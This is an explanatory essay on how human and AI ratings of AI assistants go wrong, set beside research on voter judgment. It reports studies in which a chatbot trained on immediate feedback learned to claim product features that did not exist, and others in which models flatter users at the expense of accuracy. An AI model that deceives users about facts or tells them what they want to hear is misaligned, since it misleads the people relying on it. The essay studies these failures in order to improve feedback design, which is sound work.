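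Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model makes mistakes. Its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by making things sound better than they are. That removes one incentive to deceive, but a world model that is wrong about leases or medicines would still train the chatbot to give bad advice. The shop example avoids this problem because whether a television is 8K has a clear answer.

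They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 10,000 preferences for each kind of task, all from a larger model that stood in for human judges. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the shoppers' choices fell, eventually below zero, because the chatbot had learned to claim features that products did not have. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and real value rose.

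They then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, with half using each version. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and these returns were the measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
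|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying. People rated the two chatbots similarly, though one had typically left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and the real value of the choice. This is direct evidence of human ratings failing because they came too early. But it comes from one artificial shop and small models, and the participants were not risking their own money.

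### Judging with knowledge nobody had

Showing raters the outcome creates its own problem, because people who know how something turned out tend to believe that it was obvious all along. *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government* (Herz, Kistler and colleagues, 2022) documents this tendency, called hindsight bias, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

On March 15, 2020, when the United States had recorded 68 deaths from COVID-19, researchers asked Americans how strict the restrictions on travel and gatherings should be. A month later, when there had been more than 28,000 deaths, they asked the same people to recall their March answers and to say what they now thought the government should have done in March. The researchers paid 25 cents for each answer recalled correctly. Both surveys were completed by 805 people.

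On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strictest policy, the average answer in March was 0.61. In April, people thought on average that 0.76 would have been right, and remembered having answered 0.70. Their memories had moved about 60% of the way from their old opinion to their new one, even though they were paid for accuracy.

Someone who wrongly remembers having wanted strict rules in March will think the government should have known better too. To test whether this affects trust, Herz and colleagues randomized the order of the questions. Half of the people gave their current opinion before trying to recall their old one, which makes the old one harder to remember. Their hindsight bias was 36% larger than the other group's, and their trust in the federal government fell by 0.14 standard deviations more.

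The effect on memory is solid, but the effect on trust is borderline, with a p-value of 0.047 in one statistical test and 0.099 in another. The order of the questions might also have affected trust by some route other than memory, although Herz and colleagues consider several such explanations and find that none fits all their results.

If raters of AI have the same bias, hindsight simulation could make assistants too cautious. Suppose a traveler asks whether to book a cheap flight with a short connection. Travelers make the connection 90% of the time, a gain of 10, and miss it 10% of the time, a loss of 20. The cheap flight is worth 7 on average and a safer one is worth 5, so recommending the cheap flight is good advice. Over many simulated trips, raters who score outcomes at their true value will give that advice the higher average score. But if raters who see a missed connection decide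 that anyone could have predicted it and score it as a loss of 60, the cheap flight's average falls to 3 and training favors recommending the safer one.

Simulating more trips won't correct for hindsight bias, because the bias pushes every rating of a failure in the same direction. Liang and colleagues' human study doesn't settle whether this happens in practice, because there was little room for hindsight bias in their shop. The chatbot had the table of features, so a customer who concluded that it should have known better was usually right. Hindsight bias is a greater danger with forecasts, because even a good adviser's forecasts are sometimes wrong.

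Developers could reduce the risk by asking raters to estimate how likely each result is before they learn the outcome, then showing them their estimates when they rate. A rater who sees "I thought there was a 10% chance of missing the connection" doesn't have to rely on memory. It would also help to ask separately whether the advice was sound given what the assistant could have known, and whether the user is happy with the result.

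### Choosing when and how to ask

A company could correct different errors in its ratings by asking people about each response as it appears, asking again after the consequences are known, or wording its final question so that people think about the whole conversation.

Rating each turn removes most of the need to add anything up, since a computer can average the ratings. But some faults are visible only across a whole conversation, such as an assistant that contradicts itself or keeps repeating a suggestion. Smith and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of chatbots and counted how often each method favored the one they expected to be better. These are the results for the question of which chatbot raters would prefer to talk to:

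| | Two chatbots compared at each turn | Two whole conversations compared | One chatbot rated at each turn | One chatbot rated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Trained on dialogue against untrained | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Comparing replies turn by turn worked very well for identifying the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. But this method could not distinguish the larger model from the smaller one, a task for which the rating at the end worked slightly better than the other methods. Smith and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

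Constant rating is also tiresome, and an automated judge is not yet a good substitute. Wang and colleagues built one that learns a user's preferences from their past ratings. Its scores correlated at 0.36 with users' real ratings, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for judges given no information about the user.

Of the three, only delayed ratings can catch the false claim about the television. They may also weaken recency bias, since Smith and colleagues review research in which it was strongest when people judged immediately. But delayed ratings introduce hindsight bias, and a user who followed bad advice may have left for a rival assistant before the follow-up question arrives. Simulated outcomes avoid the wait but need a world model that is reliable on the subject.

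The easiest remedy is to change the wording of the question. The framing experiment suggests that "How satisfied are you?" is a bad choice for anyone who wants an average, and that asking about performance over the whole conversation might work better. But new wording may achieve little on its own. The voters Healy and Lenz studied already meant to judge the whole term, yet they judged it by its end until someone gave them the total.

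The closest equivalent for an AI assistant would be to show users their own past ratings before asking them to judge it. Someone deciding whether to renew a subscription might see that they approved of 41 of the 50 responses they rated over six months, but only 3 of the last 10. They could then decide whether the recent failures were bad luck or a sign that the latest update had made the assistant worse.

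## Judging by features that are easy to see

Reviewing a whole record takes effort, even for someone with all their past ratings in front of them. People often avoid this by using a heuristic, a simple rule that replaces a full assessment, such as "vote for the one who looks competent" or "trust the answer that sounds sure". Each rule relies on a cue, a piece of information people use in place of knowledge about what they are judging.

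### When a heuristic works

A cue is useful only if good candidates or good responses show it more often than bad ones. It must also be hard to fake, or the bad ones will soon show it too.

Suppose 80% of accurate responses cite a source, but only 40% of inaccurate ones do. A rater compares one accurate response with one inaccurate one, picks the one that cites a source, and tosses a coin if both or neither does. This rater will pick the accurate response 70% of the time without checking any claims. If inaccurate responses also cite sources 80% of the time, this rule works no better than tossing a coin every time. At 95%, the rater picks the accurate response only about 43% of the time and would do better to ignore sources.

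The political scientist Samuel Popkin made the best-known case for voters' use of heuristics in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991). He argued that people practice "low-information rationality", using small signs from news, campaigns and daily life as evidence about larger matters. In his most famous example, President Gerald Ford visited Texas during the 1976 campaign and bit into a tamale without removing the corn husk. Popkin thought Mexican American voters could reasonably conclude that Ford knew little about them.

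Voters can learn more from seeing a candidate eat a tamale wrong than from seeing one eat it right. A candidate who gets it wrong probably hasn't spent much time with Mexican Americans, but an aide may have quickly taught a candidate the right way. Popkin also warned that a few vivid personal facts about a candidate can outweigh a long record in office.

### Voting correctly

Testing Popkin's account requires a standard for a good vote that doesn't depend on the researcher's own politics. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, describe correct voting as voting according to one's own values and priorities. By this standard, a socialist and a libertarian can vote for different candidates in the same election and both vote correctly.

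Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, ran mock presidential campaigns on a computer with 657 adults. Labels such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scrolled down the screen, six at a time, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. The labels kept scrolling while they read, so they missed other items, as voters do in a real campaign. They voted in a primary and then in a general election.

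The researchers knew each participant's opinions from a questionnaire. They assumed a topic mattered to anyone who looked it up for at least two candidates. They scored each candidate on those topics, from −1 for the worst fit with the participant's views to +1 for the best, and counted a vote as correct if it went to the candidate with the highest average. They measured reliance on heuristics by how early and how often people looked up candidates' parties, ideologies and endorsements.

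Nearly everyone used these heuristics. In the primaries, heavy use raised the chance of a correct vote by 20% among politically sophisticated participants but lowered it by almost 21% among unsophisticated ones. A likely reason is that an informed voter can infer from the label "liberal" where a candidate probably stands on many issues, while someone who rarely follows politics may learn little from it or misunderstand it.

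Informed voters had trouble when a cue, such as a candidate's party, lost its usual meaning. In one experiment, some participants faced an opposing candidate who took very liberal positions on some issues and very conservative ones on others. With a typical opponent, relying on party raised informed voters' chance of a correct vote from about 55% to 81%. With the mixed-position opponent, it lowered their chance from 77% to 58%.

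Lau and Redlawsk did not assign anyone to use heuristics, so the people who used them heavily may have differed from other participants in ways that affected their votes. For example, a confused participant might have relied on labels because nothing else made sense. The experiment with the unusual candidate is less open to this objection, because the researchers controlled which opponent people saw.

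Reading everything is not an obvious cure either. Redlawsk and Lau (2005), in *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice*, found that the classic rational strategy of seeking as much information as possible about every candidate was usually the least effective way to reach a correct vote. They had suggested beforehand that people who try to take in more information than they can handle might make more mistakes, even with information they would otherwise have used well.

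We can reasonably infer that expertise helps people use cues in AI responses too. When a response includes tests, a programmer can tell whether they check anything important, while a beginner sees only that there are some. But experts learned their cues from human work, and AI may resemble the unusual candidate. A lawyer can usually assume that a colleague who gives a precise case citation looked it up, but a language model can produce an equally precise citation to a case that doesn't exist.

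### Competence in a face

Voters also use cues that have no clear connection to the job. In 2005, the psychologist Alexander Todorov and colleagues showed people photographs of the winner and runner-up in US congressional elections and asked which person looked more competent. They discarded an answer if the participant recognized either face. The candidate who looked more competent to most people had won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races, where guessing would be right half the time. When participants saw each pair for only one second, their judgments still matched 67.6% of the Senate results.

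Judgments of honesty and likability did not predict the results, so people weren't simply picking the face they found more pleasant. Todorov and colleagues knew of no good evidence that faces reveal competence. If faces don't, this heuristic fails the first condition, and voters who use it are relying on a cue that is almost unrelated to competence.

But faces could predict winners even if no voter paid attention to them. A party may recruit its most impressive candidates for seats it has a chance of winning and, elsewhere, settle for whoever is willing to run. Safe incumbents would then face challengers who looked less competent, and would beat them for reasons unrelated to appearance.

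Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009), in *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, tested this with ratings of 972 congressional candidates' faces. The party out of office did tend to run candidates with better faces in more competitive races. After allowing for how competitive each race was and for voters' party loyalties, they estimated that a Senate challenger's face was worth about 4 percentage points among independents and 1 to 3 points among partisans. It did not decide any of the 99 Senate elections they studied. (Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2010) later published a seven-page correction to the article, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

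Two experiments in *Face Value?* provide the best evidence that looks do affect votes. Just before real primary and general elections, the researchers randomly gave voters ballots with or without photographs of the candidates, so how parties choose candidates could not explain the results. The photographs increased support for the better-looking candidates. In general elections they influenced only voters with little political knowledge, but in primaries they influenced well-informed voters too. This is probably because all the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't use party, the most useful cue, to choose between them.

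Ballot photographs show voters the candidates' faces as they choose, so these experiments may overstate how much looks matter in ordinary elections. *The Right Look* (Berggren, Jordahl and Poutvaara, 2017) summarizes research by Lenz and Lawson that found the link between looks and votes strongest among people who knew little about politics and watched a lot of television. We would expect this pattern if faces sway voters who have seen the candidates but know little else about them.

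### Answers that sound sure

Raters can see at once how long an AI response is, how it is laid out, how confident and technical it sounds, and whether it agrees with the user. All of these are easy to fake. A person usually needs years of study to talk like a cardiologist, but a model can do it after a one-sentence instruction, whether or not what it says is right.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told some models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others to sound cautious and uncertain. They also told some to use complex language and others to use simple language. One group of paid raters scored the overall quality of the responses, and another marked their errors. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

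The paid raters missed many factual errors, and they missed more when a response was assertive. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own check found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Responses with more complex, technical language also contained fewer factual errors, but the raters' estimates hardly changed with complexity.

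The models in this study are now very old, and the researchers knew the hypothesis when they checked the responses. The finding still matters because it directly shows people relying on a heuristic when they rate AI, even when asked specifically to look for errors. Telling raters to penalize falsehoods won't help much if a confident tone stops them from noticing the falsehoods.

### When the judge is a model

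Many judgments of AI responses now come from other models. Developers can use a reward model or ask a general-purpose model which of two responses is better. Either kind of model may copy people's biases, exaggerate them or add its own.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated these possibilities for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature while leaving the rest unchanged. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing the first rewrite with the original, because both rewrites carry any other changes GPT-4o tends to introduce.

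Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, which needed specialist knowledge, the three were the researchers. Four reward models and three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs.

People disliked padding and jargon when nothing else was added. They preferred the longer version 34% of the time, compared with 60% for the reward models, and the more technical version 21% of the time, compared with 48%. But people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, which chose the list almost 90% of the time.

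The reward models may have learned to favor jargon from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one response contained jargon, human annotators had chosen it 54% of the time. They needn't have liked the jargon itself, since in ordinary responses it may come with more detail or a better grasp of the subject. But a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward jargon even when it comes with neither. Although the imbalance is small and the evidence is only a correlation, this explanation fits the difference between the two sets of human choices.

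General-purpose models, a different kind of judge, differed most strikingly from people in how they judged agreement with the user. They preferred the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people in the study preferred it about 50% of the time. With roughly 100 pairs, chance could move the human figure by about 10 points either way, so it can't account for the difference.

The reward models did not share this bias. They chose the agreeable version about as often as people did, or slightly less. Despite the similar totals, their choices differed from the human majority's on about 40% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

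The human figure doesn't show that people resist flattery. The three raters agreed with one another about 74% of the time, on a measure that counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement. Three people tossing coins would average 75%. Raters may have had no strong preference between these versions, or some may have liked the agreeable tone while others disliked it.

### Why other studies find that people like agreement

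Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rated sycophantic responses highly. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute that other people had judged to be their fault, and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

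In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. After the live conversations, people who had used that model were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They were about as likely as the other group to describe their chatbot as objective or fair, so many seem not to have noticed the sycophancy.

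These results are compatible with the 50% figure because the experiments made different comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed raters two versions side by side that differed in how agreeable they sounded. Cheng and colleagues showed each person only one of two opposite verdicts. Their live chatbot treated the user's conduct as either reasonable or "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the 9% may therefore reflect a dislike of condemnation rather than a fondness for flattery.

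A personal stake may also matter, but it can't fully explain the 9% difference, which was the same whether people judged an imaginary dispute or discussed their own. Seeing the alternatives doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from preferring sycophantic AI. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected if all three were equally popular. People who chose it were especially likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to report that it gave the most useful advice.

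That last result suggests that the wording of the question matters. "Which would you rather keep talking to?" encourages people to choose the AI whose company they prefer, while "Which response is better?" encourages them to assess the quality of the response. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify which of these to judge.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be very sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version remained accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the very sycophantic one. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the four versions.

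Participants rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small advantage. Still, the pattern suggests that users rate an assistant lower when it agrees less than they are used to, but not much higher when it agrees more.

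Too much agreement may even lower people's approval of an assistant. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read responses, ranging from critical to extremely flattering, to personal and work conflicts. Trust and perceived competence rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the responses became sycophantic. People could recognize the flattery, since they rated the most flattering responses as the most sycophantic.

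These experiments show that human ratings favor agreement under some conditions, especially when the alternative is criticism. Correcting the learned judges would therefore solve only part of the problem. A company that wants honest criticism from its assistant has to ask raters whether the criticism was sound, because raters who are asked a general question about satisfaction will tend to mark criticism down.

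### Correcting for style

One remedy is to retrain the reward model on pairs in which the rejected response has the superficial feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took responses that human annotators had rejected, added jargon, padding or vagueness to them, and trained reward models to score the originally preferred response higher. Training on all three features reduced how often the models preferred the longer version from 60% to 45%, and the version with jargon from 48% to about 23%, which is close to the human rate. The models' scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

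The same treatment did not help with agreement. The reward models initially favored agreement slightly less than people did, and training them against it appears to have moved them further from human choices, though that change was well within the range of chance. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the developer's aim, since a developer who thinks people like agreement too much may want a reward model that differs from them.

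Leaderboards can make a correction without retraining anything. Arena's researchers introduced one in 2024 that takes account of length, headings, bold type and lists. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + βd)))

For length, d is the difference between the two responses' lengths divided by their sum, and β measures how much voters favor longer responses. The calculation estimates β and the models' scores together from the votes. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's responses are twice as long, so d is 1/3. If β is 0.6 (an invented figure), A wins 55% of the votes. The ordinary formula would put A ahead by about 35 points on Arena's scale, nearly twice the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026. The adjusted formula attributes the whole lead to length and gives the models equal scores.

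The adjustment assumes that voters who chose longer responses did so because of their length. Some will have chosen them because they covered an exception that the shorter response left out, and the formula doesn't distinguish these voters from those who were swayed by length alone. If thorough answers tend to be long, the adjustment removes some credit that a model earned. An adjusted leaderboard estimates how models would rank if they all wrote in a similar style, which is useful for comparing their knowledge but less so for choosing an assistant to use regularly, since its style matters too.

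Confidence and flattery are harder to count than headings. A company could measure their effect by mixing a few pairs like Bharadwaj and colleagues' into its raters' ordinary work. Both responses in these pairs would make the same claims, but one would sound more confident or flattering. In other pairs, the more confident response would be wrong, so the company could see how often raters choose it anyway and which raters need more time or training before their choices go into a reward model.

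## Relying on endorsements, reputations and party cues

People who can't assess a policy or an AI response themselves can rely on the judgment of someone better informed. Voters do this when they follow a newspaper's endorsement or a party label. People choosing an AI assistant do it when they trust a well-known company or pick the model at the top of a leaderboard. Unlike length or a confident tone, these cues have a person or organization behind them, so their value depends on what that person or organization knows and wants.

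### California's insurance measures

In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance reform measures, after campaigns that spent more than $80 million. None of the measures was clearly Democratic or Republican, so party labels gave voters little help. A month before the vote, *The Times Poll* in the Los Angeles Times found voters "obviously" confused by the rival proposals.

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Arthur Lupia (1994) surveyed people who had faced these measures, testing what they knew about each one and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on it. On every measure, the votes of poorly informed people who knew the industry's position differed from those of well-informed voters by less than 3 percentage points. For people who knew neither the details nor the industry's position, the difference ranged from 8 to 49 points.

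The insurance industry's position helped people who wanted lower premiums, even though the industry's interests conflicted with theirs. A voter who thinks insurers want to charge more can treat their support for a measure as a reason to vote against it. This works only if voters know who is behind an endorsement, and in 1988 the insurers spent some of their money through groups that looked like consumer organizations.

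Lupia's measure of knowledge gave points for leaving wrong answers blank, so someone who guessed could easily count as well informed. Stricter scoring of the same survey widens the gap to between 3 and 8 points for poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position. For those who didn't, the gap is still 11 to 36 points. Under this scoring, knowing the industry's position still helped, but it was not a near-perfect substitute for knowing the details.

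Cues can also lead people to vote like informed people without helping them vote in line with their own views. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, questioned 1,002 voters leaving the polls in San Diego in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Like Lupia, they found that people who knew the utilities opposed the measure voted much like people who knew basic facts about it. But neither group matched their votes to their own views on energy any better than people who knew neither the utilities' position nor the facts.

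Most voters in every group voted in line with their views. The common error was to favor renewable energy but vote no, which Burnett and colleagues see as a defensive response to a complicated proposal. Some of these voters may have thought Proposition 7 was a bad way to promote renewable energy, in which case the researchers counted sensible votes as mistakes. Still, their result exposes a gap in Lupia's argument, since he assumed that well-informed voters were a good standard for everyone else.

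### When advice is worth following

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins used game theory to work out when a listener can learn from a speaker who might lie. *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) describes a voter who must choose between two options and a speaker who recommends one. The voter isn't sure whether the speaker knows which option is better, or whether the speaker wants the voter to choose well.

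A simplified version shows why both matter. Let k be the probability that the speaker knows the right answer, and c the probability that the speaker shares the voter's interests. An informed friend tells the truth, an informed opponent lies, and an uninformed speaker does no better than a coin toss. A voter who follows the advice will then choose correctly with probability

kc + (1 − k)/2 = 1/2 + k(c − 1/2)

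If k is 90% and c is 80%, the voter will be right 77% of the time. If c is 50%, the advice is worthless however expert the speaker is, so a sensible voter will ignore it.

Outside forces can make up for doubts about the speaker's motives. One is a penalty for lying that exceeds what the speaker could gain from it. Another is a checker who sometimes replaces the speaker's statement with the truth. If this happens half the time, the voter will be right 75% of the time even if c is 50%. A speaker who visibly pays to send a message also reveals how much the issue matters to them, as the insurers did by spending heavily.

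The voter acts on beliefs about k and c, and those beliefs may be wrong. A voter who thinks c is 80% when it is really 30% will follow the advice and be right only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A speaker must therefore seem knowledgeable and well disposed to persuade the voter, but the voter will decide well only if those impressions are correct.

In a survey experiment with 1,464 people, Lupia and McCubbins tested what makes a speaker persuasive. They told some respondents that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on more prisons. They also asked respondents how much they thought the host knew about the subject and how often they agreed with him. Lupia concludes that these two beliefs determine a speaker's influence, and that shared ideology matters mainly as a basis for them.

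The evidence for outside forces, such as penalties for lying, is less consistent. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan 2010) reports a large number of experiments in which describing a claim as testimony rarely made a significant difference to people's responses. People should believe testimony more than an ordinary statement, because witnesses in court and before Congress can go to prison for lying. But a penalty may keep a speaker honest without making listeners more trusting, perhaps because they don't think about the penalty or doubt that anyone will enforce it.

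### Voters who follow their leaders

Party labels and leaders' endorsements are the cues voters encounter most often. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people's opinions on national issues come largely from politicians, officials, journalists and experts. In his model, a message changes someone's mind only if the person receives and accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at recognizing and rejecting those from the other side.

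Suppose the opposing party campaigns for a tax cut (the numbers here are invented). People who pay little attention to politics have a 20% chance of hearing the argument and a 90% chance of accepting it if they do, so 18% change their minds. People who follow politics closely have a 95% chance of hearing it but only a 20% chance of accepting it, so 19% change their minds. People in between have a 60% chance of hearing it and a 60% chance of accepting it, so 36% change their minds. In this model, knowledge protects people from the other party's leaders but makes them more likely to absorb the views of their own party's leaders.

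Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) found that voters do judge politicians on performance, but that they often pick a politician first and adopt that politician's policies afterwards. Cambridge Blog's *How Do Voters Form Their Political Preferences?* (2023) gives the example of Republican voters, who became more protectionist when Donald Trump campaigned against existing trade deals in 2016. The article suggests that people feel more comfortable when they agree with the candidate they support, and lose little by changing their minds because one vote won't decide trade policy.

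Key's polls could not show whether switchers' opinions or their choice of candidate came first. Panel surveys can help because they interview the same people more than once. In the summer of 2000, for example, some people supported George W. Bush but opposed his plan to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. The campaign then made the plan well known. Voters who choose politicians for their policies should have moved towards Al Gore, while those who follow a leader should have kept supporting Bush and dropped their objection. Either way, a single poll in November would have found their opinions and votes in agreement. A panel can show which had changed, and Lenz found that it was mostly their opinions.

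In panel data, voters can appear to copy a candidate's position when they haven't. Many people answer policy questions carelessly, so a Bush supporter who opposed the plan in summer may have misread the question and given a more accurate answer later. Bush's arguments may also have convinced some voters, which is different from copying him.

Experiments deal with the first problem by assigning messages at random. EGAP's *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.* summarizes research in which constituents received letters from politicians about policies that some of the constituents opposed. A letter that only stated the politician's position made opponents significantly more likely to support the policy, while letters with a long justification had no significant effect. The two effects may not differ from each other, so this doesn't prove that reasons are useless,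 but some people evidently changed their positions without being given reasons.

More recent work suggests that people don't follow their party's leader blindly, though. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) showed Americans arguments for policies on 24 issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's view often moved people more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed, so partisans seem to have treated the leader's opinion as one more piece of evidence.

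Adopting a party's position can be reasonable by Lupia and McCubbins's standard. A voter who trusts a party's motives and thinks it is well informed should give weight to its views on trade. But this harms accountability, because politicians learn little from their supporters' approval of a policy if those supporters adopt every new policy they announce.

Something similar could affect ratings of AI, though this is an inference. A user who trusts an assistant may adopt its opinion on a disputed question and then rate its later answers highly for agreeing with that opinion. A company could look for this as Lenz did, by asking users for their opinions on the question before they consult the assistant and again a month later.

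### Model names and political reputations

A company's name is the nearest equivalent of a party label for an AI response. People react to labels that describe who wrote a text. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline (2023) asked people to rate persuasive writing by human experts and by AI. People rated an expert's text more highly when they knew a human expert had written it, but knowing that AI had helped to write a text made no difference to its rating.

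That experiment compared AI with people rather than comparing different companies' models. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) varied the models' names, but used AI models as raters. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten short blog posts, one per topic. All three then judged the posts with no names, with the correct names and with two sets of false names.

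Judges generally rated a post more favorably when it was labeled "Claude" and less favorably when it was labeled "Gemini", regardless of who wrote it. As a judge, Claude picked its own posts as best 60% of the time when they were labeled correctly, but only 18% of the time when they were labeled "Gemini". False names changed how often a post was picked as best by up to 50 percentage points, but changed scores for qualities such as coherence by no more than 12. A likely reason is that a small preference can change the winner when several posts are almost equally good.

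These results are a reason to hide names from AI judges. We can't tell from this study whether people would react as strongly, and ten topics are too few to say much about either company's general reputation. But human raters often know whose model they are judging. Someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT knows that OpenAI made the model, so any loyalty to the company can affect the rating.

A company's reputation can also be political. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to think the answers leaned left. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

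Perceived slant measures bias only indirectly, since an accurate answer can sound partisan to someone who dislikes its conclusion. But Republican annoyance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the two parties agree. The result also suggests how a party cue could affect ratings of AI. If people hear from politicians they trust that one company's assistant is biased, they may mark down its answers even on subjects unrelated to politics, just as partisans blame the other side for a weak economy. This too is an inference, which researchers could test by showing such a statement to some people, chosen at random, before they rate answers about cooking or algebra.

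Arena reduces the problem by hiding models' names until people vote, but the responses themselves can still identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of five assistants had written a response, and it was right 97% of the time. People are surely worse at this, but a regular user may recognize an assistant's usual phrases, layout or way of declining a request.

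Even a few such people could matter. Suppose two models are equally good, 5% of voters recognize one of them and always vote for it, and everyone else splits evenly. The recognized model would win 52.5% of the votes and lead by about 17 points on Arena's scale, almost as large as the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026. Correcting for length and headings would remove some of what makes a model recognizable, but it can't remove the loyalty of voters who have already recognized it.

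### Leaderboards as endorsements

Arena's published ranking is itself a cue. A person who picks the top model is relying on the votes of thousands of strangers. Most of them presumably wanted good answers, so their interests were similar to the person's own. It is less certain that they could tell which answers were good, because a voter can easily prefer the worse of two answers about a drug interaction.

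Boudreau and McCubbins (2010), in *The Blind Leading the Blind*, studied a close parallel in which people could consult a poll before making a decision. People were more likely to consult it when the problem was hard and when they had little relevant skill. But the people polled didn't know the answers to hard problems either, so the poll was least useful when people were most likely to consult it. Polls improved decisions when they favored the right option, but made people choose worse than they would have alone when they favored the wrong one. The size of the majority made no difference to either result.

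If people use leaderboards in the same way, they will rely on them most when choosing a model for work they can't check, such as legal research. Votes on such work are also the most likely to reward a confident tone. People may give a small lead as much weight as a large one, even when it is within the margin of error. A ranking by lawyers who had checked the citations would meet Lupia and McCubbins's conditions much better, though it would cost more and cover fewer models.

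### Debates and critiques as advice

Developers have begun to offer raters advice written by AI. In one method, a model points out faults in a response before a person rates it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Both methods are meant to help people supervise models on questions they could not answer alone.

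In a debate, the judge knows that one speaker is arguing for the wrong answer but not which. So c is 50%, and if the debaters only state their conclusions, the judge should learn nothing. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested this with 324 students. The students had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a math problem and earned 50 cents if they were right. Before they chose, two fellow students who had seen the solution each recommended an answer. One adviser earned money when the students chose the right answer and the other when they chose the wrong one, and nobody else knew which adviser was which.

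These are the estimated changes in the chance of a correct answer, compared with having no advisers:

| What the opposing advisers faced | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | +14 (not significant) |
| A 50% chance that someone would correct a false statement | +23 |
| A chance to give reasons and answer each other | +44 |
| A $1 penalty for lying | +51 |
| A $15 penalty for lying | +56 |

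Penalties worked by making the advisers more honest. Reasons also helped, although the adviser who gained from wrong answers still lied every time. A good reason apparently let listeners check the answer for themselves. The model's formula leaves this out because it treats advice as a recommendation without reasons.

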